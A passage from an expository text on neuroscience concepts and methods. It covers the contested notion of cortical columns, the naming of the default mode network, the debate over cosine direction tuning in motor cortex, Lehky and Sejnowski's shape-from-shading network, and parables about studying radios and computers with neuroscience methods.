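Hubel and Wiesel worked near Mountcastle at Johns Hopkins University and adopted his method. They found columns of cells with the same preferred orientation, and also ocular dominance columns, whose cells respond mainly to the same eye. They noticed the ocular dominance columns clearly only after giving kittens an artificial squint. About 85% of cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in the squinting kittens nearly every cell responded to just one, and cells that preferred the same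 eye lay together. Hubel and Wiesel then found a weaker version of this grouping in normal cats.

The new columns were shaped like slabs. In monkeys, Hubel and Wiesel damaged a layer of the LGN that carries signals from one eye, then stained the dying axon endings in the cortex. The endings formed stripes between a quarter and half a millimetre wide. Da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, argue that "column" was already a misnomer by then, but that nobody could get rid of the word.

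It was also unclear whether orientation columns were separate units. In one long recording, the preferred angle changed by 10 degrees each time the electrode advanced 25 to 30 micrometres. These steps could have been real, or the electrode's coarse tip could have been sticking in the tissue and jumping forward. Hubel and Wiesel counted 32 vertical bands of cells along a stretch with only 22 changes of angle. They conceded in 1974 that researchers would have to either broaden the definition of a column or accept that the orientation system was not strictly columnar.

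Despite these doubts, Hubel and Wiesel combined the two systems into the "hypercolumn", a block of cortex with a full set of orientations and a slab for each eye. Their drawing of it, the ice-cube model, became a standard textbook picture. Haueis argues that the model concisely described 15 years of recordings but explained nothing that their earlier wiring proposal hadn't already explained.

In 1978 Mountcastle extended the idea to the entire cortex. He proposed that every area consists of columns that perform the same computation, and that areas differ because they receive different inputs. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". A column was now also supposed to have definite anatomical edges. If he was right, neuroscientists could learn the basic operation of the whole cortex by working out how one column works.

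### Three problems that better methods did not solve

Haueis and Margulies identify three problems with this idea: columns have no anatomical boundaries, many areas lack columnar responses, and columns vary between and within species.

Mountcastle tried to solve the boundary problem with the minicolumn, a vertical band of cells about 0.03 millimetres across. Anatomists had counted about 110 cells in small cylinders of this kind throughout the cortex. Mountcastle proposed that cells connect more strongly up and down within a minicolumn than sideways, so the connections would mark its edges. A full column would consist of many minicolumns.

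Early anatomical work supported him, but later measurements did not. Da Costa and Martin cite an estimate that 92% of a minicolumn's boutons, the small swellings where axons pass signals to other cells, belong to cells more than a tenth of a millimetre away, a distance of several minicolumns. In the cat's visual cortex, the nearby branches of one upper-layer cell's axon can spread over about 0.6 millimetres, enough to cover a whole hypercolumn, so the cell can connect to others that prefer the opposite orientation to its own.

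The second problem is that many areas are not organised in columns. The primary auditory cortex has several maps of sound features, but these often occupy only some layers. In MT, a visual area that processes motion, the preferred direction does not change in discrete steps, and cells sensitive to depth lie in patches that do not line up with the map of direction. Columns are therefore at most one of several ways the cortex is organised.

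Comparisons between animals are the strongest evidence that columns aren't essential to what the cortex does. Rats and squirrels have cells sharply tuned to orientation but no orientation columns. Cats have whiskers but no "barrels", discrete patches of cortex that each represent one whisker. Guinea pigs have barrels even though they don't sweep their whiskers to explore as rats do.

Ocular dominance columns vary even among squirrel monkeys. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton, a former student of Hubel and Wiesel, and Daniel Adams reported that 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no columns and others had them in only part of V1. Neither group had obvious difficulty seeing. According to *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, researchers had at first assumed that the columns help the brain see depth by combining the two eyes' images. Horton and Adams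 described "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

Older staining methods could have missed columns that were there. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes Show Absence of Ocular Dominance Columns in the Striate Cortex of Squirrel Monkeys* tested this by silencing one eye and mapping genes that switch on quickly when cells are active, and still found no columns.

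Rodent research shows that not every reported absence of columns is final. Da Costa and Martin wrote in 2010 that the mouse has nothing like the textbook columns. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* later described groups of neurons there that prefer the same eye. This makes columns more widespread than they had seemed, but it doesn't explain how some squirrel monkeys see well without them. Those monkeys show that normal sight does not require ocular dominance columns, though the columns might still be useful in other monkeys, since differently wired brains can arrive at the same result.

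### Retire, replace or keep

Haueis and Margulies propose that researchers retire a concept when it persistently fails to contribute to its central goal. The failure must be persistent because every concept has gaps, and later work may fill them. They think the column meets this condition because its three problems remain after seven decades of better methods and revised definitions.

Replacing a concept makes sense only if researchers still think the goal it served is worth pursuing. The new concept must also avoid the old one's problems, or they have only changed the label. Biologists replaced "germ plasm" with "gene", but later attempts to replace "gene" with the narrower terms "cistron", "recon" and "muton" did not catch on.

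Horton and Adams see no reason to expect a common building block in the cortex, so they would give up the search for one along with the concept of the column. They want neuroscientists to describe the circuits and responses of each area separately.

Da Costa and Martin want to keep the goal but replace the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between cell types. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* gives the basic scheme. The thalamus, the relay structure that includes the LGN, sends signals to layer 4, which projects to layers 2 and 3. Those layers project to layers 5 and 6, which send signals back to the thalamus. Cells in the scheme also excite or inhibit one another within and between layers. The scheme does not specify a width or a number of cells, so it needs no boundaries, and neighbouring cells can respond to different things.

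*Mapping the Matrix* (Douglas and Martin, 2007) gives a reason to keep looking for a repeating circuit. Researchers have recorded much the same kinds of response wherever they have put electrodes in V1, which would be surprising if the underlying circuits were not fairly uniform. The paper also cites a simulation in which a circuit measured in the cat's visual cortex, with a few changes, could perform the function of an area that controls eye movements in monkeys. That is encouraging, but a simulation can show only that such a circuit could perform this function.

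The replacement avoids the boundary problem because it makes no claim about boundaries, but it is more than a new label, since anatomists can check its other claims by counting connections. Whether it holds for all mammals is an open question, and *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit* notes that a considerable number of cortical areas depart from the six-layer plan. It is unclear where the scheme would start in an area without a clear layer 4.

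Other researchers have kept the column as a building block. *The Neocortical Column* (2012), a collection that includes da Costa and Martin's article, calls columnar organisation "currently the most widely held hypothesis" about how the cortex processes information. One of its editors, Henry Markram, led the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a column of rat cortex in detail. Douglas and Martin object that no cylinder cut from the cortex would contain a whole local circuit. A detailed simulation could still be useful, but the modellers would have to choose its boundaries.

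Researchers can also keep using the word "column" without accepting the theory. Haueis and Margulies accept that columns exist in some areas of some animals. Researchers use these columns to check whether a new imaging method can resolve fine structure, and to study how the cortex evolves and develops. Neither use requires columns to be the same everywhere.

Da Costa and Martin credit the idea of the column with making possible much of the most influential work on the cortex, including studies of how early visual experience shapes the brain. They add that Mountcastle, Hubel and Wiesel were lucky not to start with rodents. The choice of animals also helps explain the mistake, because the theory of a universal building block grew out of a few areas in cats and monkeys, where columns are conspicuous.

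### A network named after something every area has

In 1997 Gordon Shulman and colleagues reported that the same set of brain areas becomes less active when people begin many different tasks. To interpret this decrease, researchers needed to know what the resting brain was doing. In 2001 Marcus Raichle and colleagues looked for a baseline with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow and oxygen use.

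Their measure was the oxygen extraction fraction, the share of the oxygen arriving in an area's blood that the area uses. They divided each area's fraction by the average for the whole brain:

ratio = oxygen extraction fraction in one area / average for the whole brain

In people resting with their eyes closed, the ratio was close to 1 throughout the brain. Raichle and colleagues called this balance between blood supply and oxygen use the "default mode" of brain function. The balance also seems to matter clinically, since it breaks down in diseases of the brain's blood vessels.

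Meanwhile, physicists working on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, had found that activity in related areas of the brain slowly rises and falls together when a person is at rest. They called this correlation functional connectivity. In 2003 Michael Greicius and colleagues showed that the areas that become less active during tasks are also functionally connected, and this set of areas became known as the default mode network.

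The name "default mode network" does not fit the definition of the default mode as a ratio of 1, because every area of a healthy resting brain has that ratio, including the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Haueis quotes Raichle's later statement that the default mode is characteristic "of all areas of the brain at all times". Researchers can identify the network by its correlated activity or by the decrease in its activity during tasks, but not by the ratio.

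The term spread despite this mismatch. Researchers have since studied the network in mind-wandering, autobiographical memory, and conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia. By Haueis's standards, "default mode network" is open-ended but not anchored. He noted in 2022 that researchers still had no agreed account of the network's function that would explain why it appears in so many settings.

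### When an ambiguous name helps

Haueis and Margulies defend ambiguous terms mainly with the example of the "default mode network", and they call the term's vagueness strategic ambiguity. Researchers can all use the name while disagreeing about what the network does. The "function" in functional connectivity could mean processing information, or it could mean upkeep that holds a brain system together, even during sleep. Among researchers who favour information processing, some think the network supports thoughts about oneself, and others think it retrieves memories of past events.

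The argument is plausible, but the term's success is weak evidence for it. Greicius and colleagues had found a set of areas that other laboratories could also find with a common type of scanner, which might have been enough to start a field under any name. "Task-quiet network" would have left the same hypotheses open and been more accurate, without implying that these areas in particular are the brain's default.

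Ambiguity about what something does is fairly harmless when researchers can agree on what they are talking about. Two laboratories that disagree about whether the default mode network supports memory or thinking about the self can still locate the same brain areas. They can then run a task on which their hypotheses make different predictions, and the results could show either hypothesis to be wrong.

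The ambiguity of "functional" becomes harmful when researchers take evidence for one meaning as support for another. Correlated activity at rest is good evidence that some areas form a system. But a researcher who calls the correlation "functional" and concludes that the areas think together still needs an experiment to support that conclusion, because upkeep could produce the same correlation.

An ambiguous term can also become so broad that no result counts against it. "Column" came to refer to pillars, slabs and perhaps continuous gradients, at widths from a few hundredths of a millimetre to half a millimetre or more. Hubel and Wiesel called it "a matter of taste and semantics" whether the whisker barrels were columns. Douglas and Martin list "column" and "module" among the terms that neuroscientists use to cover what they do not know, and compare such terms to the phantom island of Buss,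 which appeared on charts of the North Atlantic from 1578 until 1856. Researchers do find the default mode network when they look for it, unlike the island, but it could still lack the function they attribute to it.

Haueis and Margulies suggest tying the name "default mode network" to a property from a 2016 study by Margulies and colleagues. That study arranged cortical areas along an axis according to their patterns of correlated activity, with sensory areas at one end and the default mode network at the other. Haueis and Margulies interpret the axis as running from concrete to abstract, and the network as processing the information least directly tied to the senses.

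This proposal is more informative than the label "default mode" because it could be false. Haueis's earlier account required a concept to pick out a cause, but the 2026 version also allows properties that are not causes, such as an area's place in a pattern of connections. The network's place on the axis meets that looser standard. But the axis is derived from correlations, and "abstract" is an interpretation of it. Researchers could test the proposal directly by disrupting activity in these areas and measuring whether abstract thought suffers more than perception.

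## Direction tuning in motor cortex and a network that reads shape from shading

Even an accurate, repeatable tuning curve can fit several accounts of what a cell does. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about one such case in the motor cortex, the brain area most directly involved in producing voluntary movements. The same problem is clearer in a small artificial network from 1988, because its builders chose what it would compute.

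### Reaching in eight directions

In the 1960s Edward Evarts recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they pushed and pulled a handle, and found cells whose firing varied with muscle force. He and others usually compared two opposite directions, too few to draw a tuning curve. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) used eight directions in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*.

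They trained four rhesus monkeys to hold a light handle over a lamp in the middle of a flat surface. After one to three seconds, one of eight lamps on a circle around it came on, and the monkey moved the handle 8 centimetres to that lamp to earn a drink. Of 606 cells related to arm movements, 323 were active in this task. Of these, 241 had a preferred direction, in which they fired most, and their firing fell off gradually on either side of it. For about three-quarters of the 241, a cosine described the curve well:

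r = b + k cos(θ − θ*)

Here r is the firing rate, θ is the direction of movement and θ* is the cell's preferred direction. The constant b is the average rate over all directions, and k is how far the rate rises above b in the preferred direction.

One cell had a b of 32.4, a k of 22.6 and a preferred direction of 161 degrees, where 0 degrees is to the right and 90 degrees is away from the body. Its curve gives 55 spikes per second for a movement at 161 degrees, 32 for one at right angles to that and 10 for one in the opposite direction. The cosine explained 95% of the variance in the cell's eight average rates.

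Because the tuning is so broad, a single cell's firing rate is a poor guide to where the hand is going. This cell fires at 32 spikes per second for two opposite movements, one at 71 degrees and one at 251. Only one cell in the sample fired for just one of the eight directions. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore suggested that many cells with overlapping tuning curves together produce a movement.

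The researchers interpreted the tuning curves cautiously. To start a handle moving left, a monkey has to push it left, so the task partly confounded the direction of force with the direction of motion. They wanted to know whether the same tuning would appear when a monkey pushed against something that did not move. They also found that many of the cells were silent during other movements that used the same muscles, which is hard to explain if the cells simply control muscles.

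The cosine fit also needs some caution. Suppose a cell fires at 40 spikes per second for movements at 90 degrees and not at all for the other seven directions. The best-fitting cosine has a b of 5, a k of 10 and a preferred direction of 90 degrees. The preferred direction is right, but the curve predicts 15 spikes per second where the cell produced 40, and it explains only 29% of the variance. Sanger (1994) showed that this method will find cosine curves for large classes of arbitrary responses, because it picks out only the part of a response that has one peak and one trough around the circle. In 1982, Georgopoulos's group guarded against this by calling a fit good only if it explained at least 70% of the variance. In later experiments the group required only statistical significance, which a fit can reach even if most of the cell's response has some other shape.

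### The population vector

In 1986 Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner combined the cells' signals. Their monkeys reached in three dimensions for lighted buttons 12.5 centimetres from a central one. The firing rates of 224 of the 282 cells they studied fitted a cosine. For each movement, the researchers gave every cell an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the difference between the cell's firing rate and b, and the arrow pointed the opposite way if the rate was below b. They called the sum of all the arrows the population vector.

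Four invented cells show how this works on a flat surface. Their preferred directions are right, forward, left and back, and each has a b of 20 and a k of 10. For a movement 30 degrees forward of right, their rates are 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. Subtracting 20 from each leaves 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. The left cell's value is negative, so its arrow points right and adds to the right cell's arrow. In the same way, the back cell's arrow adds to the forward cell's. The arrows sum to 17.3 to the right and 10 forward, which is 30 degrees forward of right, the same direction as the movement.

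With the 224 real cells, the population vector was on average 15.8 degrees away from the direction of the movement. With 12 cells chosen at random, the error was about 30 degrees. When the researchers trained a monkey to wait up to three seconds after seeing the target, the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement during the wait. In 2008 Schwartz's group used population vectors to let monkeys feed themselves with a robotic arm.

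Many researchers took this success as a sign that the motor cortex sends out the direction of the hand's movement in space and that the spinal cord then selects the muscles. Sanger's analysis undermines that inference. If the cells respond consistently to the direction of movement and their preferred directions are evenly spread, it follows mathematically that the population vector points along the movement. The four invented cells would give the right answer whatever their function, as long as their curves were cosines. Sanger concluded that the same recordings might also predict joint angles or muscle lengths. He still considered the experiments important because the consistent responses and the even spread were real discoveries, but he thought the population vector added nothing to them.

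### Why a muscle signal gives the same curve

Suppose the hand moves at speed s in direction θ. Its velocity has a rightward part, s cos θ, and a forward part, s sin θ. Now take any quantity q that is a weighted sum of those two parts, with weights p and w:

q = p(s cos θ) + w(s sin θ) = sA cos(θ − θ*)

Here A is √(p² + w²), and θ* is the direction of an arrow that goes p to the right and w forward. The second step is ordinary trigonometry. If a cell's firing rate rises in a straight line with q, so that r = b + gq, then

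r = b + gsA cos(θ − θ*)

This is the tuning curve from the reaching experiments, with k equal to gsA. The derivation does not require the cell to have anything to do with direction.

The speed at which a muscle shortens is a quantity of this kind. From a fixed starting posture, a small hand movement changes a muscle's length roughly in proportion to the movement's size, and the effects of moving right and moving forward add up. In an invented example, a muscle shortens by 0.6 millimetres for every centimetre the hand moves right and 0.8 millimetres for every centimetre it moves forward. The hand moves at 20 centimetres per second. A cell fires at 20 spikes per second at rest and adds 0.75 spikes per second for every millimetre per second of shortening.

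| Direction of movement | Muscle shortening (mm per second) | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 12.0 | 29.0 |
| 45° | 19.8 | 34.8 |
| 90° (forward) | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| 135° | 2.8 | 22.1 |
| 180° (left) | −12.0 | 11.0 |
| 225° | −19.8 | 5.2 |
| 270° (back) | −16.0 | 8.0 |
| 315° | −2.8 | 17.9 |

A negative number means the muscle is lengthening. The firing rates lie exactly on a cosine with b = 20, k = 15 and a preferred direction of 53 degrees. A cell that signalled the direction of the hand in space, with the same three values, would have an identical tuning curve. Recording more repetitions or directions from this starting posture would not help tell the two cells apart.

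Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi made this argument in 1988. According to *Kinematic Coordinates in Which Motor Cortical Cells Encode Movement Direction* (Ajemian, Bullock and Grossberg, 1998), he showed that the observed tuning can arise even if a cell controls how fast several muscles change length. The derivation is the same for several muscles as for one, because a weighted sum of cosines with the same period is another cosine.

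Changing the arm's posture can separate the two explanations. With the elbow bent differently, the invented muscle might shorten by 0.8 millimetres per centimetre of rightward movement and 0.6 per centimetre of forward movement. The cell's preferred direction would then move from 53 degrees to 37, but it would stay at 53 if the cell signalled direction in space. Researchers had already found in the 1990s that preferred directions shift with hand position and arm posture.

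Ajemian and colleagues used a model arm with a shoulder and an elbow to work out how a cell's preferred direction should shift with the arm's posture under three hypotheses. If the cell encodes direction in space, its preferred direction never changes. If it encodes direction relative to the line from shoulder to hand, its preferred direction turns with that line. If it responds to a particular combination of joint rotations, its preferred direction turns in a different way. They compared these predictions with recordings that Shraga Hocherman and Steven Wise had made while monkeys moved their hands along curved paths, and the joint-rotation hypothesis fitted best. This counts against a code for direction in space. It is weaker evidence that the cells encode joint rotations, because muscle lengths change along with the joints and the three hypotheses did not include muscle lengths.

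### A muscle model and its critics

By the late 1990s neuroscientists had reported that the activity of cells in the motor cortex correlates with the hand's direction, speed, position and acceleration, with force, with the position of the target, and with the order of movements in a sequence. W. T. Thach had noticed the problem as early as 1978, when he wrote that "all types of neuron that were looked for were found". It is hard to see how the spinal cord could use such a mixed signal.

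In 2000 Emanuel Todorov proposed that the motor cortex simply activates muscles, and that most of these correlations follow from how muscles work. A muscle that is already short, or is getting shorter, pulls less hard for the same activation. The cortex therefore has to send extra activation to make up for the hand's position and velocity. In a simplified form, with distances in metres and forces in newtons, his model for a human arm is:

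cortical output = force on objects + (1 × acceleration) + (10 × velocity) + (50 × displacement)

In a smooth reach of 10 centimetres lasting half a second, the hand's speed peaks at about 0.38 metres per second, so the velocity term reaches 3.8. Its acceleration peaks at about 2.3 metres per second squared, so the acceleration term reaches 2.3. Someone who recorded from this cortex would find that its output followed the hand's velocity better than its acceleration, and might conclude that it did not control force, even though the output in this model only activates muscles.

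Todorov also tested a standard way of labelling cells. In 1994 James Ashe and Georgopoulos had asked which of four variables best predicted the firing of each of 290 cells, and target direction had ranked first. Todorov ran the same analysis on 290 cells simulated from his model, none of which had a separate signal for direction.

| Label | Real cells | Simulated cells, same analysis | Simulated cells, correct labels |
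|---|---|---|---|
| Target direction | 47% | 43% | 0% |
| Velocity | 40% | 39% | 49% |
| Position | 7% | 16% | 46% |
| Acceleration | 7% | 2% | 5% |

The analysis labeled some cells as direction cells, although the population had none. The four variables are correlated during a reach, so a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration can look more like direction than like any of its components. Todorov added that even a correct method would give labels that depend on the task, because the same cell could look like a position cell in a slow movement and an acceleration cell in a fast one.

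Replies appeared in the same journal later that year. Todorov had blamed part of the error on a step in which Ashe and Georgopoulos took the square root of the firing rates. Ashe and Georgopoulos repeated their analysis without that step, and direction still accounted for the most cells, at 43%. Todorov answered that leaving out the square root still gave 26% direction cells in his simulation, where the correct figure was zero. This seems a good answer, because the repeated analysis showed only that the result was stable, and a biased method can give a stable result. Todorov could measure the bias because his simulation, unlike the monkey recordings, came with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the cells worked.

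Daniel Moran and Schwartz criticized the muscle model instead. They wrote that it treated muscles as springs that pull even when inactive, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. Todorov repeated the disputed calculation using a much more detailed muscle model, with 19 parameters taken from experiments, and got a similar result. Stephen Scott, who was more sympathetic, pointed out that the model only showed that other interpretations were possible and did not disprove a code for hand movement.

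The cells that fire while a monkey waits to move are a bigger problem for Todorov. His model ties cortical activity to muscle activity, and during the wait the muscles are not yet moving the arm. He had to assume that the spinal cord somehow blocks the signal until it is time to move.

Sergio, Hamel-Pâquet and Kalaska (2005), in *Motor cortex neural correlates of output kinematics and kinetics*, made the kind of comparison that was needed after the 1982 experiment. They recorded 132 cells in two monkeys as they pushed against a rigid handle or moved a heavy one in the same eight directions. Moving a heavy handle takes a push to start it and an opposite push to stop it. While the monkey was braking, the direction signalled by many of the cells shifted away from the direction the hand was still moving, and the muscles' activity shifted in a similar way. A cell that signalled only the hand's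 direction and speed would not do this. The result doesn't mean that motor cortex activity is a copy of muscle activity, but it does rule out the simplest reading of the cosine curve for those cells.

### From tuning to dynamics

In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues suggested that asking which variable each cell represents was the wrong approach. They treated the motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the activity at one moment largely determines the activity at the next:

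dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the list of all the cells' firing rates, u is the input from elsewhere, and f is a rule for how the rates change. Under this view, researchers try to find f, and a cell may contribute to a movement without representing anything outside the brain.

Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 recordings from single cells in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. The firing rates of many cells rose and fell in patterns that matched no obvious feature of the reach. But when the researchers plotted certain combinations of the firing rates against each other, the activity traced an arc that turned the same way for different reaches. The activity just before the movement determined where each arc started and how large it was. The rotation was surprising because a single reach is not a rhythmic movement. The researchers proposed that the cortex adds together a few such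 brief oscillations to form the bursts of activity that the muscles need.

Like a cosine tuning curve, a rotation in recorded activity doesn't establish what mechanism produced it. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger simulated cells tuned only to hand velocity. When these cells responded with different delays, the simulated population's activity also rotated. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues similarly objected in 2019 that rotation appears whenever cells reach their peak activity one after another.

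Michaels and colleagues shuffled each cell's responses among the different reaches while keeping the overall relationships between cells. Rotation depended on the original matching of responses to reaches in the real recordings and in a simulated dynamical system, but not in the simulated tuned cells, so they did not conclude that the rotations were meaningless. They then trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another, and found both rotations and tuning to movement variables. A dynamical system can therefore produce tuning curves as a by-product, and the old recordings also fit the new theory.

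The theory may not cover everything the motor cortex does. In 2020 Aneesha Suresh and colleagues reported that activity during grasping did not show the rotations seen during reaching. Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano had earlier found that when monkeys moved their arms freely, the posture at the end of a movement influenced the cells' firing especially strongly. They suggested that tuning to direction dominates within a small region of space and tuning to posture over a larger one. If so, the standard task, with its short reaches from a single starting point, was well suited to finding cells tuned to direction.

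The dynamical account is now part of the standard teaching of neuroscience. The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* calls the 2012 article foundational and counts nearly 1,500 citations. Older descriptions are still in use. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* introduces population coding through the eight-lamp experiment. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* derives directional tuning from the geometry of the arm and the dynamics of its muscles, and says that the origin of the tuning is still debated more than three decades after the first cosine tuning curves.

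### A network that measures curvature

In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained an artificial network to work out how a surface curves from the way light falls on it, then examined its units as a neuroscientist would. They could check their interpretation against the right answer, which nobody can do in the motor cortex.

People easily read shape from shading. A ball in a black-and-white photograph looks round because it gets gradually darker on the side away from the light. The network received images of elliptic paraboloids, which are smooth hills and hollows that bend by different amounts, called the principal curvatures, along two perpendicular directions. The side of an egg, for example, curves gently along its length and more sharply around its middle. The network had to find both curvatures and their orientation whatever the direction of the light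 (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1990, *Neural network model of visual cortex for determining surface curvature*).

The network had three layers.

- The input layer had 122 units with round receptive fields, half excited by light in the centre and half by darkness there, much like the cells that Kuffler had found in the cat's retina.
- The hidden layer, between input and output, had 27 units. Nobody told these what to respond to.
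- The output layer had 24 units. They covered six orientations for each of the two principal curvatures, with separate units for surfaces that bulge out and surfaces that bend in.

Each output unit was broadly tuned, so its activation depended on both the amount of curvature and the orientation. As with cells in the motor cortex, it took several units together to specify a surface.

The researchers trained the network by back-propagation. For each image, this procedure compared the 24 output activations with the correct ones, then worked backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) included back-propagation in a course for neuroscientists.

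After training, Lehky and Sejnowski mapped the hidden units' receptive fields. Many had long excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, like those of simple cells in the visual cortex. When they tested the output units with bars of light, some responded like cortical cells that fire most strongly to bars of limited length. The network had learned to estimate the curvature of smoothly shaded surfaces, but a neuroscientist who recorded from it without knowing its history would probably have reported bar detectors and edge detectors.

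### Why an edge detector can measure a curve

A little geometry shows why such a receptive field is useful for shading. Suppose a shallow surface bends only from left to right, with height ½cx², where c is its curvature and x is the distance from the middle. Its slope at x is cx. For a matt surface with gentle slopes, the brightness is roughly

brightness = h − mcx

where h depends on how much the light comes from straight ahead and m on how much it comes from the right.

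If h is 0.8, m is 0.6 and c is 0.5 per centimetre, the surface has a brightness of 0.86 0.2 centimetres to the left of the middle and 0.74 the same distance to the right, with a smooth change in between. A unit that subtracts the right-hand brightness from the left-hand brightness gives 0.12, or 0.24 if the curvature doubles. The same unit would respond far more strongly to a sharp edge between white and black, so an experimenter who tested it with edges would call it an edge detector. When the images show only smooth surfaces, though, its activation measures curvature multiplied by the sideways part of the light.

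This unit's response alone cannot distinguish a hollow from a hill. If the light comes from the left and the hollow becomes a hill, m and c both change sign and the brightness stays the same. The network has to combine many units that respond to different parts of the surface, because away from the middle of a larger patch the shading carries information that this approximation leaves out. Each unit's contribution therefore depends on how later units use its output.

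### The projective field

Lehky and Sejnowski called the pattern of a unit's connections to the next layer its projective field. The projective field describes how the unit affects the units it drives, whereas the receptive field describes what drives the unit. Their main argument was that a researcher must know both fields to know the unit's function.

In the invented example below, two hidden units have identical receptive fields, and a neuroscientist would label both as preferring vertical bars. The table gives each unit's weights to four output units.

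| Output unit | Weight from unit A | Weight from unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis, bulging out | +1 | +1 |
| Vertical axis, bending in | +1 | −1 |
| Horizontal axis, bulging out | −1 | +1 |
| Horizontal axis, bending in | −1 | −1 |

When unit A is active, it raises both outputs for a vertical axis and lowers both for a horizontal one, so it helps the network report orientation. Unit B raises both outputs for a surface that bulges out and lowers both for one that bends in, whichever way the surface is turned. Someone who recorded only from A and B could not discover this difference with any bar, grating or photograph, because the two units always have the same activation.

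The hidden units of the trained network differed in a similar way. Their outgoing weights showed directly that some mainly affected which orientation the output layer reported, while others mainly affected whether it reported a surface as bulging out or bending in.

The projective field was easy to read here because the hidden units connected directly to the output units, whose meanings the researchers had chosen. In a deeper network, most units connect to other units whose function is also unknown, so interpreting a unit's outgoing weights requires first working out what those other units do. Researchers can instead change a unit's activation and observe the final output, and some interpretability work describes parts of language models by their effect on the text produced.

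### What this implies for visual cortex

The network has bar-shaped receptive fields but performs a task other than detecting bars or edges. It is therefore unsafe to infer that a cell with such a receptive field must be there to detect them, though that inference had seemed natural since Hubel and Wiesel. One counterexample is enough to show this, even though the network was tiny and brains probably do not learn by back-propagation.

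The network is much weaker evidence that real simple cells measure curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski showed that cells of this type could contribute to seeing shape from shading, but the visual cortex could use the same cells for edges, texture and shading at once. Similar receptive fields also appeared in Olshausen and Field's program, which had a different goal, to describe natural images with few active elements, so the resemblance to cortex doesn't show which goal the cortex has. Some of the resemblance may also come from the round input fields that Lehky and Sejnowski built in, since adding together a row of round fields makes a long one, as in Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for simple cells. Training a network with the same inputs on a task unrelated to shape would show how much the curvature task contributed.

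To test the idea in an animal, neuroscientists would need to know which cells a given simple cell drives and what those cells do. That is difficult in the visual cortex, where one axon can reach thousands of cells and the next stage is no better understood than the first. The motor cortex is a better place to try, because some of its cells connect almost directly to muscles. In 1980 Eberhard Fetz and Paul Cheney recorded one cortical cell together with several arm muscles and averaged each muscle's activity just after the cell's spikes. For some cells, certain muscles became slightly more active a few milliseconds after a spike, which suggests a short pathway from the cell to those muscles. This is still a correlation, because another cell that tends to fire at the same moment could produce the same effect. But the brief delay makes it much more specific than a preferred direction, and it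 reveals at least part of the cell's projective field, which the cell's activity during eight reaches from a central lamp does not.

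## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Neuroscientists still disagree about what direction tuning in the motor cortex means, and they have no known correct answer to check their interpretations against. But they can test their methods on a machine that engineers designed and fully understand. If a method gives a misleading picture of the machine, they have a reason to be more careful with its results from brains. For years this test was only a story scientists told to criticize their own methods, but in 2017 two researchers carried it out on a computer chip.

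### Broken radios and a damaged computer

In *What Do Neural Nets and Quantum Theory Tell Us About Mind and Reality?*, Werbos retells a story that the neuroscientist Charles Gross told on the first day of a course. Researchers buy a thousand radios to find out how radios work. They pull a vacuum tube out of one, the radio whines, and they call the tube the "whine center". They pull a capacitor out of another, hear a scratching noise, and call the capacitor the "scratch center". Eventually they have a map of the radio, but it only shows what goes wrong when parts are missing. The tube's job might be to amplify the signal, and the whine is just what comes out of the speaker without that amplification.

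The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it but seemed to understand it less and less. A school mathematics teacher had once advised Lazebnik to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

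His biologists sort the radio's hundred or so parts by colour and shape. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot radios with metal particles, and look for interesting faults. Someone finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The objects are aerials for different wavebands, which an engineer would probably have guessed at once.

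Lazebnik accepts that this approach sometimes works. If one part has burnt out, the biologists can replace it with a part from a working radio. But they won't be able to fix a radio with several parts out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a good one and has the same connections. He thinks engineers do better because they have a formal language. A circuit diagram gives the connections and values of the parts according to fixed rules, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit should do and recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen.

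*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is a story about neuroscientists who study a computer with the methods they use on brains. One group measures the heat coming off the computer's parts and finds that the processor, memory and disk become active together when the computer opens a file. A colleague finds that they are also active together when the computer is idle, much as brain-imaging researchers found the default mode network. A third scientist lowers an electrode into the processor, finds a point that is active for certain numbers and announces a "number representation area", but the point actually carries one binary digit in the computer's maths unit.

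The characters' one useful result is a way to diagnose broken disk controllers from heat measurements, which they learn by comparing 25 computers that have the fault with 25 normal ones. They still don't know how a computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms, and that experimenters need to know enough about modelling to use it.

Lazebnik and Brown were free to decide what their characters would find. A real test needed a real machine.

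### The chip

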